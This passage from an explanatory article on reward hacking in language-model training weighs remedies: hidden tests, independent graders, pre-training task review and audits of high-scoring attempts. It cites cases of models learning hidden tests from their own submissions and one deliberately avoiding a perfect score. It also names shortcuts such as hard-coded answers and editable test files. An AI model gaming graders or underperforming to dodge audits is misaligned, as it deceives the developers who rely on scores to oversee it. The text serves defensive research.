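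Two other simplifications could change the result in either direction. In the toy model, getting better at a task doesn't help a model that is also thinking about its grader. In practice it probably would, which would make reward-seeking easier to learn. The toy model also ignores the tokens a real model has to use to reason about its grader. These could make reward-seeking harder to learn, although one general habit may still be easier to learn than hundreds of separate skills. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring these quantities in small models built for the purpose before applying the equations to a large run.

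None of this is a good reason to train on fewer environments. In the experiments on environments, variety produced some of the clearest gains outside the training tasks, and a narrow set encourages a model to memorize answers. The theory suggests putting more effort into the graders as the number of environments grows. That is difficult in practice because a developer who adds hundreds of environments also adds hundreds of graders that might be faulty.

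### What the remedies catch and miss

**Hidden tests** catch solutions fitted to the visible ones. If the grader in the opening example also tried 20 pairs of dates the model had never seen, the program with three stored answers would fail. Hidden tests don't cover every mistake, and they offer little protection if the model can change how they run, so the developer should run them on a separate clean copy. They can also become less useful over time, because a model may learn about them from its own submissions, as in the GPT-5.6 Sol case, and a policy graded on the same tests in every pass through the data gets feedback on them each time. Environments that generate fresh tests reduce this problem.

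Independent checks make it less likely that a wrong attempt earns a reward. If one grader accepts 20% of wrong attempts and another accepts 10%, and their errors are unrelated, both accept only 2%. But if each accepts 90% of correct attempts, requiring both to accept lowers that share to 81%, which slows learning. The larger problem is that errors are often related. Two graders working from the same incomplete description will overlook the same requirement, and adding a third such grader won't help.

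**Reviewing tasks before training** can keep a developer from wasting compute on flawed ones. Reviewers can look for answers left in a project's history, or for test files that the model can edit, and can try to earn the reward without doing the work. A review can find only the flaws that the reviewers, or the model they use to probe the task, test for. As the policy improves during training, it may find others, so a task that passed at the start may need another review.

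**Auditing high-scoring attempts** can reveal shortcuts that nobody anticipated, because the auditor reads what the model did. But an audit can miss rare shortcuts. If 2% of successful attempts use a shortcut, an auditor who reads 50 successful attempts has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 5%, although a long run could still reinforce the shortcut thousands of times. Auditors should also read some attempts with ordinary scores, since the model in the Claude Mythos case deliberately avoided a perfect score.

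Højmark and colleagues suggest that their belief test could help developers decide when to inspect a training run more closely. A sudden rise in the model's sensitivity to the grader might mean that the grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend. Nobody has yet shown that the test works as an early warning.

A developer who discovers a shortcut can repair the grader, which removes the reward for it in every later attempt. If the developer instead penalizes only the attempts that an audit catches, the others are still rewarded. Højmark and colleagues worry that a reward-seeking model trained this way would update its beliefs about what graders reward in that setting without changing its underlying aim.
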